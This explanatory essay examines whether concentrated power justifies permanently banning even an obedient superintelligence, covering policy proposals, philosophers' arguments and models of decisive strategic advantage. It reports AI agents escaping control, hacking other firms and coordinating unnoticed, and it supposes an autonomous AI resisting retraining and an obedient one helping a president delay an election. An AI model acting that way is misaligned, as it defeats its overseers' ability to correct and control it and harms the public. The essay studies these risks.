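# Power concentration as a reason to oppose even aligned superintelligence permanently

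## What an aligned superintelligence is and why some would still ban it

Superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that would outthink every human at nearly everything. Several large technology companies are trying to build it, and scientists, politicians and campaigners have asked governments to stop them. Most of these people fear that nobody could control such a machine. A smaller number worry that if it did obey its owner, the owner would gain power that nobody else could check. If they are right, learning to control superintelligence would not settle whether anyone should build it, and a ban might have to be permanent.

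### How far above human ability

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, defines superintelligence in its *Statement on Superintelligence* as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A chess program can beat every grandmaster without meeting this definition or giving its owner political power, because chess is a single task. Jeffrey Ladish, who signed the Statement, took "cognitive tasks" to include persuasion, hacking, research and politics, in a comment that the blogger thezvi reprinted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. People use these skills to win and keep power. Because software copies easily, whoever had one such system could soon have many.

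Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means something less capable than superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use "AGI" for AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, while superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs. They say superintelligence might quickly follow AGI because AI systems that help with AI research produce better AI systems, which then help more. This loop could run fast enough to be called an "intelligence explosion". Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, instead use "AGI" for AI that is superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. They note that others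 would call this superintelligence, so their arguments about "AGI" apply to superintelligence too.

No system in December 2026 meets the Institute's definition, but AI has been getting closer to it. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, already have a crucial role in AI engineering, according to Rendall and colleagues, so the research loop may have begun. In August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) points out that this is the most dangerous rating in the company's own framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their systems escaped human control and hacked into other companies' computers. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, adds a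 case from July in which over 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet by themselves and coordinated for nearly two weeks before the company noticed. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI could outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many people now expect AGI within a decade, Rendall and colleagues report, and a few think it has already arrived.

### What "aligned" can mean

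Alignment means getting AI to do what people want, but researchers disagree about what it covers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a joint statement of what safety researchers should work on, gives a common definition, which is that an AI's goals, values and behaviour should match what its creators or operators intended. In practice, much of the research looks only at behaviour, because scientists still largely don't understand what goals or values today's systems have, if any. But a system can do what its operators intend without having good values, and neither following their intentions nor having good values guarantees that it is safe for everyone else.

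Suppose that a president, ten weeks before an election she expects to lose, asks a superintelligence to help her postpone it by a year.

An obedient AI (the technical term is "intent-aligned") reliably tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values, and a capable obedient AI would act on the intention behind an instruction. It would work out that the president's real aim is to stay in office, and help her do so. It might draft an emergency decree, choose the legal theory most likely to survive in court, and work out which governors and generals would object and how to win each of them over. It might also warn her that the plan could fail or that she could come to regret it, but if she still insisted,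 it would go ahead.

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) gives one common concept of alignment as an AI doing "that which we want it to do". Who "we" are matters little for a program that sorts photographs, but when people want incompatible things, as the president and her opponents do, the system has to follow someone in particular. The holder is the person, company, state or body whose commands an obedient superintelligence follows. This may not be the person typing the commands. If the company that built the system could quietly override the president's orders, the company would be the holder.

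An autonomous (or value-aligned) AI acts on good values of its own and may refuse its operators. It would decline to help the president stay in office illegitimately, but it might offer to work on her campaign, or to draft a bill if the constitution lets the legislature move the election date. If she then told engineers to retrain it until it complied, it might resist that too. Many people who otherwise like the idea of an autonomous AI object to such resistance, which is one reason the choice between obedience and autonomy is hard.

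Anthropic has already put something like this refusal in writing. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models and is central to their training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's site, quotes a passage under which Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The passage compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic also warns in the constitution's preface that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the document. The passage is therefore good evidence of what one company wants, but not of whether a far more capable successor would hold to it against a determined president.

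Safety for everybody else is a separate matter, and neither kind of system guarantees it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues this from safety engineering, where harm to others counts even if it results from the intent itself. By that standard, the obedient system that postponed the election was dangerous to the voters even though it worked well. The autonomous one might be dangerous too. Its values could be slightly wrong, or it could block a delay that an invasion had made reasonable, and perhaps nobody could overrule it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, seems to have meant this broader kind of safety when he asked for systems that cannot harm people "whether through misalignment or malicious use" (quoted in Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

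People who say they would oppose "even an aligned superintelligence" because of the power it gives usually mean one that obeys its operators. An autonomous one raises different worries, since its operators could not simply order it to do what they want.

### "Not yet" and "never"

A conditional ban forbids something until stated conditions hold. A permanent ban has no such conditions, so it would stand even if someone showed that superintelligence could be safe and obedient. The two sound alike in ordinary political talk, and their supporters often march together. Asking people whether they would still want a ban once superintelligence had been shown capable of being safe and obedient would reveal which kind they support.

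The best-known call for a conditional prohibition is the Statement on Superintelligence. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025, with backers including the prince, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. More than 70,000 people have signed the Statement, by the Institute's count. In a national US poll that the Institute released alongside it, Hardin reports, 64% agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist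 who signed, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

Other "not yet" positions differ mainly in how long they expect to wait. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants a global moratorium "as soon as we can, for as long as necessary", which could be a very long time but is not meant to be permanent. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, another nonprofit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 to give society more time to prepare, and spreading power across more companies and countries in the meantime, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

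The clearest proposal in American politics to ban superintelligence permanently is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. It would pause other advanced AI only until a new federal agency had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence more broadly than the Future of Life Institute does. It includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so, and any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A critic objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has these traits. The objection has some force against the wording, but it doesn't address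 whether a ban on actual superintelligence should ever end.

At least one critic of the Statement said he objected less to a permanent ban than to a conditional one. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, told the Statement's defenders that he would have kept quiet if it had simply read "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the clause about waiting for proof of safety because he could not see how research would proceed under it. thezvi, who had signed the Statement, doubted that Ball would have kept quiet.

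Sanders's main reason for the bill is loss of control. In an Associated Press interview that appears in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), he asked whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control". He also objects to the future resting with "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", but the announcement focuses far more on loss of control. The permanence of the ban is therefore not quite fully supported, because the published summary has no exception for a superintelligence that reliably obeys, and the main reason for the bill would not apply to one.

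### The argument from power

Power concentration would be a reason to ban even an aligned superintelligence, and it has been raised for some time, often as a secondary point. In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, lists among the likely harms of AGI a concentration of economic, social and political power in a few private hands, potentially greater than that of nation states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI that is mostly about alignment failure, says in passing that superintelligence "may be highly power-concentrating" if someone manages to align it. A forum post, *The perpetual technological cage*, adds to the Statement's two conditions the worry that the United States or China, or both, may be building a cage for the rest of humanity. The post still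 treats uncontrolled failure as the bigger risk and concludes only that "now is not the time".

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, Torges (2026) assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers have solved alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in control of them intend. On those assumptions, he estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The figure comes from gut estimates and a simple model that takes more gut estimates as its input, so the exact value deserves little weight. It matters more that his scenarios begin with alignment already solved.

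The power argument for a permanent ban is that an obedient superintelligence would give its holder power that no other person or institution could in practice block, remove or punish, and that nobody should have such power. On this view, nobody should ever build one, even if engineers learn to make it perfectly obedient.

The loss-of-control argument runs differently. It begins with a system whose goals differ from the ones its designers meant to give it. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so a capable enough system has a reason to acquire them, and humans who might switch it off or change its goals are in the way. MIRI concludes that human extinction is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon with anything like current methods. Alignment is the proposed cure, since a system that wants what its designers want has no such reason to move against them.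 (Whether the cure is attainable is a separate dispute.)

According to the power argument, alignment is the source of the danger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare the risk of losing control with the risk of concentrated power, and observe that nobody can use a system to carry out a plan unless it follows them at least fairly well. A would-be dictator could no more control a misaligned superintelligence than anyone else could. A breakthrough in alignment research would therefore weaken the case for a ban based on loss of control and strengthen the case based on power. By contrast, this summer's escapes are reasons to fear loss of control and signs that the companies do not yet have the command over their systems that the power argument assumes.

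A person can hold both arguments, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung nearly do. They think it plausible that no human can be trusted with an aligned system able to dominate humanity. Yet they recommend technical safeguards and, above all, good governance rather than a permanent ban, and they think some approaches to alignment could in principle avoid adding to the risk of misuse. To argue from their premises to a permanent ban, one must also show that the holder's lead would amount to a decisive strategic advantage, large enough to dominate every rival, and that no form of governance could keep the holder in check.

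## The argument premise by premise

Parts of the power argument for a permanent ban appear in philosophy papers, campaign documents and forum posts. Together, they make six premises and a conclusion.

1. An obedient superintelligence does what its holder wants.
2. It would give the holder more power than everyone else could muster.
3. The checks that restrain powerful people today would not bind that power.
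4. Whoever has unchecked power will in time abuse it, or such power is wrong in itself, however its holder uses it.
5. Neither designing the system differently, nor giving many people their own, nor governing it well would remove the problem.
6. What people lose by never building superintelligence does not outweigh the danger.

Therefore, a ban should outlast the solution of alignment.

### Which premises matter most

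The conclusion fails without premise 1, 3, 5 or 6. Without premise 2, the conclusion is narrower, because the danger might stay inside one country. Premise 4 contains two alternatives, and only one has to be true.

Premise 1 mostly restates the definition of obedience. Whether anyone can build such a system is an open question, but this argument, unlike most cases for caution, assumes that engineers one day will. For example, Bess (2020) argued in *Plan B for Strong AI* that humankind should not build superhuman machines unless someone can show that they are "reliably stable and obedient". He also expects these machines to give their creators immense power, but he treats this mainly as a temptation that will make restraint difficult.

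Premises 2 and 3 are empirical predictions about what the technology could do and how well institutions would stand up to it. A holder who could defeat every army would have little to fear from a court, but a president might also escape the courts, legislature and press of her own country without being able to defeat any other country. That tyranny would give her own citizens a reason to want a ban, but a worldwide ban would be much harder to justify unless most countries were likely to become tyrannies too.

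Premise 4 combines a prediction with a moral claim. The prediction is that holders will sooner or later abuse their power, and few would dispute that the abuse would be terrible. If some kind of holder turned out to stay decent, the case for a ban would weaken. The moral claim is that unchecked power is wrong in itself, and no amount of good behaviour by the holder could refute it. But anyone who relies on the moral claim alone has to say how bad it is to live under power that nobody misuses, especially if that power might cure their illness.

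Premise 5 is mostly empirical, and it makes the ban permanent. If no existing institution is fit to command a superintelligence, that justifies only a conditional ban, lasting until a better institution exists. A permanent ban requires showing that no institution could ever be fit, which is a very large claim to make about arrangements nobody has tried. A ban on all superintelligence also needs a further reason to reject autonomous systems, because one that refused to help a tyrant would not give its operators the power that premises 2 to 4 describe.

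Premise 6 is a moral comparison that depends on many facts, such as which diseases would go uncured, whether a ban would work, and how much power its enforcers would gain. The comparison also has to account for any doubt about the other premises. A one-in-ten chance of permanent world dictatorship might justify a ban if the world would lose little by going without superintelligence, but not if superintelligence would save billions of lives.

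### Friederich's three catastrophes

The philosopher Simon Friederich gave the fullest early statement of the power argument in a 2023 paper in the journal AI and Ethics. He considers "AGI" that surpasses human intelligence in almost every respect, and uses "aligned" to mean obedient. He reasons that cognitive skill brings power, so people with a monopoly or near-monopoly on aligned AGI could have far more power than nuclear weapons or today's surveillance technology can provide. He describes three kinds of catastrophe that could follow.

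Aligned AGI could concentrate military power in its owner's hands. It could be a more versatile weapon than any that exists, and the owner could aim it more precisely than a nuclear arsenal. The owner might not need to build nuclear weapons, because the AI could manipulate, bypass or replace the people who control the existing ones.

In another, totalitarian scenario, a dictator would use AI surveillance and automated policing to suppress opponents at home, and military superiority to overpower enemies abroad, perhaps eventually ruling the whole world. Dictatorships often become unstable when several people hope to succeed the ruler. Friederich suggests, while admitting that this is speculative, that a dictator could use AI research to live much longer and so delay the struggle over succession.

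In the last kind, a dictator loses power to his own AGI. He starts by using aligned AGI as a tool, then gives it more and more autonomy because it handles rebels and foreign rivals better than he can. Eventually he has handed over most of his power and can't take it back. Humanity then ends up under the uncontrolled AI that the loss-of-control argument warns about, even though the engineers succeeded in aligning it.

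Friederich calls each of these scenarios extremely speculative, but he claims that some lasting, worldwide catastrophe from misuse is probable and perhaps inevitable, given enough time. The first operators might use AGI to reduce poverty, slow climate change and prevent pandemics. But he thinks AGI would almost certainly have bad operators eventually, either because power changed the first ones or because other people took over. He therefore sees misuse as a danger that lasts as long as aligned AGI does, whereas misalignment mainly threatens the transition to it.

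The weak point is the assumption that the power will remain available for a later, worse holder to abuse. A decent early holder might dismantle it or use it to constrain their successors. Friederich thinks it would be very hard, perhaps impossible, to persuade people with that much power to give it up. He may well be right, but this is a guess about the character of a few people, and it is less certain than the claim that a bad person will eventually turn up.

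He sees little promise in relying on rival operators to keep each other in check, or in laws that reserve AGI for elected leaders and limit what they could do with it. An AGI aligned with a political leader would be like an army that puts the leader's wishes above the law, so other people would have to restrain the leader without its help, even though it had multiplied the leader's power. He is more hopeful about design, because he thinks democracies could aim for AGI that doesn't answer to any particular person. He therefore rejects premise 5, at least tentatively.

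Friederich mentions a permanent ban but does not commit to one. He allows that one could see a ban, whether permanent or only for the foreseeable future, as the truly precautionary choice. But he expects that forbidden AI research would be hard to separate from permitted research, that enforcement would be intrusive, and that developers abroad would carry on while the democracies that abstained lost influence over the result. After writing the paper, he said that AGI development might have to slow down radically, which is still far less than a permanent ban.

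He cites *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), a critique of how scholars study threats to human survival, for the permanent option. On the page he cites, Cremer and Kemp criticize the philosopher Toby Ord for ranking AI as the biggest existential risk of the next hundred years yet recommending research into aligned AGI "instead of delaying, stopping or democratically controlling" AI. They don't argue for a permanent ban there. Elsewhere in the paper, they ask why outright bans should be less feasible than carefully speeding up some technologies and slowing others. They point to a 1976 treaty against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research in that field.

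Their worry about power also differs from Friederich's. They object to a small elite deciding which risks everybody else will run, and they want ordinary citizens to deliberate and approve the policies. A citizens' assembly might well vote to build AGI. They come closest to Friederich's concern when they discuss nuclear weapons, which led the United States to give the president alone the ability to launch an attack. But they present this as a warning about emergency powers and draw no conclusion about obedient machines.

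### Power gained by permitted use

AI companies try to stop misuse by training their systems to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help building a bomb. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre argues that such safeguards will do nothing to prevent the concentration of power, because power can also build up when people use the systems "in permitted ways that profit their providers".

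Imagine a firm whose AI runs other businesses better than their managers can. Its customers dismiss most of their staff and pay the firm instead, and after a few years much of the economy depends on the firm. Nobody has asked the AI for anything a safeguard would block. Anthropic's rule against helping anyone seize power illegitimately might not cover this either, because every sale was legal.

Aguirre is right about safeguards of this kind, but there are other possible remedies, such as competition law, taxes and public ownership, which act on the firm rather than on the AI's behaviour. He is more tentative about these. He doubts that regulation would stop companies from replacing their workers wholesale, or governments from using AI for surveillance and weapons, but he thinks people might find ways to adapt if they had much more time, which is a reason for delay. The imaginary firm, however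 rich, does not have unchecked power unless it can also ignore a court that orders its break-up.

Aguirre describes an AGI that could go well for humanity. People would build it carefully, keep it under control, govern it by agreement among many stakeholders, and prevent it from becoming superintelligence. He thinks present circumstances rule this out. The website for his essay, Keep the Future Human, likewise opposes highly intelligent, general and autonomous systems only "until we can guarantee they are secure".

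### Who holds which version

Aguirre thinks the question of who should hold superintelligence would hardly arise, because nobody could. He compares a person commanding a superintelligence to a fern controlling General Motors. In a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), the host asked whether he worried that someone with sole control of a very powerful AI would use it to gain power over the world. He did "a little bit", but he found it hard to believe that a system could be strong enough to overwhelm everyone else and still obey one nefarious person. In the subtitle of a later essay, which Keep the Future Human advertises, he writes that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it".

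Aguirre's reasoning is partly about speed. If an AI ran a thousand times faster than its owner, each hour she took to answer a question would be like six weeks for the AI, so it would have to make most decisions without her. This is a good reason to think that she couldn't supervise it, and perhaps that she couldn't check whether it was still loyal. It doesn't follow that the AI would stop trying to do what she wanted, which is all that obedience means in premise 1. Aguirre points out that parents can be devoted to their children's interests without being under their control. A superintelligence might serve its owner in a similar way, at everyone else's expense.

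Some people are surer than Aguirre that control is impossible. Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* denies that the control problem has a solution. It relies on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who argued that nobody can understand or predict even today's AI well enough to control what comes later. Stop AI, a civil-resistance group, demands a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI because no experiment could prove that it would stay safe forever. The group would require the staff of a new federal AI agency to believe that the control problem is impossible to solve. It also says that AGI could permanently destroy democracy and will take most jobs, but it would want the ban without those reasons.

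Philosophers who defend a permanent ban have also been concerned with human survival. According to Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that humanity may need such a ban to avoid extinction. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest winning one by harnessing workers' anger at rapid automation. The workers would be protesting over their jobs, but the purpose of the ban would still be to prevent extinction.

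Other advocates, such as MIRI and Sanders, are mainly concerned with whether superintelligence can be controlled. They also object to the power it would give whoever holds it, but they don't say whether that power alone would justify a ban.

Few people have explicitly stated that concentration of power alone justifies never developing superintelligence. Some may hold this view without writing it down. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% of Americans think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, but that figure doesn't show why they think so.

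The 2023 forum post *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* may be the closest thing to a written statement of this argument. It argues that advocates of AI safety should say "We should just not build AGI" and support specialised tools instead. Even an aligned AGI, it argues, would enormously boost the values of whoever made it, whether that was an authoritarian state, a corporation, an ideologue or a kind person with blind spots. The author also suspects that "make Dave the God-King of Earth" would be easier to program than a set of rules that everyone could accept, which would give the worst people a head start.

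The post asks you to imagine that you can launch an aligned AGI at the push of a button, but first all eight billion people on Earth must walk past you one by one. Each is told what the button will do, and is given a gun and permission to shoot you. The author guesses that you would be dead before the hundredth person. The thought experiment illustrates the claim that most people would regard the launch as an attack on them, however good your intentions. But the author's first reason against AGI is the risk of extinction, and the post does not call a peaceful, coordinated path to aligned AGI completely hopeless. It ends by saying that humanity is not ready to hand over its future "and perhaps we may never be", so it opposes the launch now, but not necessarily permanently.

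A commenter on the post objected that if Google built an AGI that did only what Google wanted, another company could sell one that did what its customers wanted, and people would buy that. The commenter thought that anyone arguing that AGI would be bad in general probably had to show that AI would improve very fast. The author conceded much of this, acknowledging that the post had mostly assumed an intelligence explosion in which the winner takes everything, and that slower progress might make the situation less dramatic.

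The author did not concede that AGI would then be like any other technology. An army with spears or guns still depends on its soldiers' morale and can mutiny, whereas an army of aligned AGIs can't. This is a strong point for premise 3, even if progress is slow. It doesn't help premise 2 much, because a rival who caught up in time would also have an army that couldn't mutiny.

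## Could the first holder overpower every rival?

An army that can't mutiny can still be defeated by another army. Premise 2 is that the first holder of a superintelligence would not face this risk, because all its rivals together could not match it.

Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. By his 2014 definition, quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an actor has one when its technology and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", whether or not it uses them. An actor that did use them could create what Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control such things as taxation and territory. A democratic world republic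 could be a singleton, and Bostrom thinks a good singleton would have advantages, such as an end to arms races. A bad one would be worse than a bad state, because no other state would be left to invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example.

### How a small lead could grow

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' public statements about advanced AI into three camps. Experts who accept premise 2 belong to the "dominance doctrine". They expect AI to take over most or all AI research before long, so whoever had the best AI would also improve it fastest, and a small lead would keep growing. The leader would use its AI for weapons, hacking and industrial production until it could neutralize its opponents' defences quickly and easily. It would then stop every other AI programme, by threat or by force, and nobody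 could challenge it again.

Some of these experts hope for a deal rather than conquest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed in 2024 that once the United States was clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits in return for a nonproliferation regime. He expected China to accept because it would know it could not win, so the deal depends on the same overwhelming lead that conquest would.

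Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" also expect very fast progress, but they think nobody will control the result. Supporters of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to do much of the work people do now, but not to produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others. Since the power argument is based on the assumption that someone will control the AI, the dispute over premise 2 is mostly between the dominance and replacement doctrines.

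*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the most concrete account of how a lead might turn into weapons. In its example, 10,000 copies of an AI work around the clock, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed, which adds up to the labour of a million researchers. Fitting a decade of AI progress into a year would require only a tenfold speedup overall, so the example leaves a lot of room for delays.

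They then distinguish two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue most adversaries but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. It might have a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure all at once, or much better drones. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by tracking every submarine and mobile launcher, or by building a missile defence that works. Only the strategic monopoly is a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison is imperfect, since smallpox and many thousands of local allies also helped the Spaniards.

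Some papers assume Premise 2. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of the race to AGI, sets the payoff for coming second at about zero. A model with that assumption may explain why countries that believe in a decisive advantage would race for one, but it can't show that the advantage exists.

### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose a follower reaches each level of AI capability L months after the leader, and capability doubles every d months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d), so the same lag in months can mean a small or a large advantage, depending on how quickly capability doubles.

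| Capability doubles every | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 2 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The shorter doubling times come from forecasts of AI automating AI research. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, cites an estimate that better software currently has the same effect as doubling computing power about every six months. Automation might make this three to six times faster, shortening the doubling time to one or two months.

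A lead that grows this way can also shrink again. For example, two countries might each double their AI capability once a year, with one six months ahead, or 1.4 times as capable. The leader then automates its research and doubles its capability every month for six months, which makes it 64 times as capable as the follower. After that, the easy improvements run out, and it goes back to doubling once a year. The follower now has its own six months of monthly doubling, which cuts the lead back to 1.4 times. The leader is more than ten times as capable as its rival for just under six months, so that is how long it has to use that advantage.

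The leader's actions in those months may matter more than the size of the factor. The formula assumes a fixed lag, but the leader could lengthen it by wrecking the follower's data centres, and the follower could cut it to almost nothing by stealing the leader's system.

A country whose software gives it the equivalent of 64 times as much computing power is not 64 times as strong, and nobody knows how much stronger it is. A factor of three might be enough to break into every military network a rival has, while a factor of 1,000 might not be enough to find its submarines. The leader would be uncertain too. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are often wrong, so a government might have a decisive advantage without knowing it, or start a war because it wrongly thought it had one.

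### Outgrowing everyone else

A leading country might not need a war to overpower its rivals. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers whether a country could come to dominate through economic growth alone. Today, richer countries can't usually turn their output directly into more workers. After AGI, they could spend it on more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output to buy still more of them. Growth might then keep accelerating, and an economy that started out larger would pull steadily further ahead.

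Trade complicates this, because countries that trade with each other grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries formed a trading bloc, the bloc would outgrow it. To win by growth alone, a country or alliance would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could give the United States that share. An increase comparable to Britain's during the industrial revolution would raise the American share to about 70%.

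Forethought takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might teach workers at a German factory to build better robots, leaving both the robots and the knowledge of how to make them in Germany. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology spreading, which would mean preventing its own companies from making a lot of money abroad.

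Sytsma built a model to find out when an economic lead lasts. Two blocs compete, and the leader starts 3 to 24 months ahead in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. The gaps then grow or shrink according to how quickly each side learns, copies and reinvests. About a fifth of the 4,000 simulations ended in convergence. In about half, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

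These figures are shares of the assumptions Sytsma tried, so they shouldn't be read as odds. In the model, a technology gap reinforces itself, as it would in an intelligence explosion, whenever one parameter is positive. Sytsma drew that parameter uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations assumed an explosion from the start. Those simulations produced 96% of the hundredfold gaps. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen can reasonably discount most of the alarming results.

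The model does show that a lead can, in principle, grow without an explosion. When hardware isn't scarce, this happens if

βρ > λₓλ_z

where β is how much a bloc's AI improves through use, ρ is how much better AI increases its use, and the two λs are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use change by themselves. Both λs are negative when rivals tend to catch up, which makes their product positive. In other words, learning and using have to reinforce each other faster than copying wears the lead away. This loop alone produced only two of the 2,024 hundredfold gaps. Another 80 came from leaders that reinvested their income in hardware.

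Even with an explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to appear on average, which would give a worried rival a long time to respond. But economic measures alone might not be enough. Sytsma also simulated followers that tried to cut off the leader's chips and supply chains once its income reached five times theirs. The strongest version of this policy prevented the gap in 93% of the cases without an explosion, but in only about 12% of the cases with one.

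### Factories and submarines

Most people who doubt premise 2 accept that AI could become very clever but doubt that cleverness turns into power quickly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think of AI as a "normal technology", expect organizations to take decades to adopt it fully, as they did with electricity.

Construction delays are long compared with the leads. Sytsma gives 2.5 to 6.5 years for building a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. A superintelligence might shorten those times, but a leader with a six-month window would probably have to work with the factories it already had. Bottlenecks can also protect a leader, because a rival short of chips can't catch up. In Sytsma's model, this is one way early advantages last.

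Software attacks avoid most of these delays because they don't require new factories. If a leader did turn a brief lead into a lasting one, it would probably start by hacking its rivals' AI projects, which would give it time to build its weapons.

Nuclear weapons are a harder problem for the leader. If a rival had 300 warheads and the leader could destroy or intercept 99% of them, three would still get through, and the leader could not rehearse the attack. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that nuclear states could use countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. His argument has some historical support. Hendrycks and colleagues, who take seriously the danger that a superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence, acknowledge that America's Cold War programme to shoot down Soviet missiles never produced an impermeable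 defence despite heavy spending.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison shows that we could be wrong about what is possible, but it gives no reason to think that disarming a nuclear power is possible, and some things stay difficult however clever you are.

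But only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so a leader that never solved the problem of nuclear retaliation might still dominate most of the others, except those a nuclear power was willing to protect. Premise 2 would strictly be false in that world, because a few governments could punish the leader, but people in unprotected countries would still be vulnerable.

### Copying and stealing

A rival that can't keep up with the leader's research might steal the results. A trained AI system is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that today's cybersecurity can't stop a determined state from taking such a file, so competitors may always be able to catch up by theft. They would need a lot of chips and enough skill to run the system and keep improving it, but China and the United States would still be well placed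 to steal from each other.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replied that stealing secrets would become much harder during an intelligence explosion. Once AI systems did all the research, no human employee would know the important secrets, so there would be nobody to bribe. A leader whose AI was also better at cyberdefence might then keep its discoveries to itself. The commenter thought even a small country could outgrow the world this way if it had a head start of years, or "months maybe", and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

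Rivals can also learn a lot without stealing anything. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match the best American ones at a fraction of the cost, despite American restrictions on chip exports. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a short companion article to the RAND report, warns against reading too much into this, because two countries can have equally good AI while one uses far more of it. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that a leader could come to dominate without any sudden jump in technology.

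### Whether rivals would strike first

Hendrycks and colleagues think that powerful states would try to stop a rival from building a superintelligence. They would spy on the project, then bribe insiders or send hackers to spoil its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack its power supply or cooling and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres. Putting the data centres underground would not save the project, because construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still sabotage it.

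They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. If they are right, governments' belief in premise 2 might keep it from ever coming true. A state that feared a rival's decisive advantage could also attack a project that would never have produced one.

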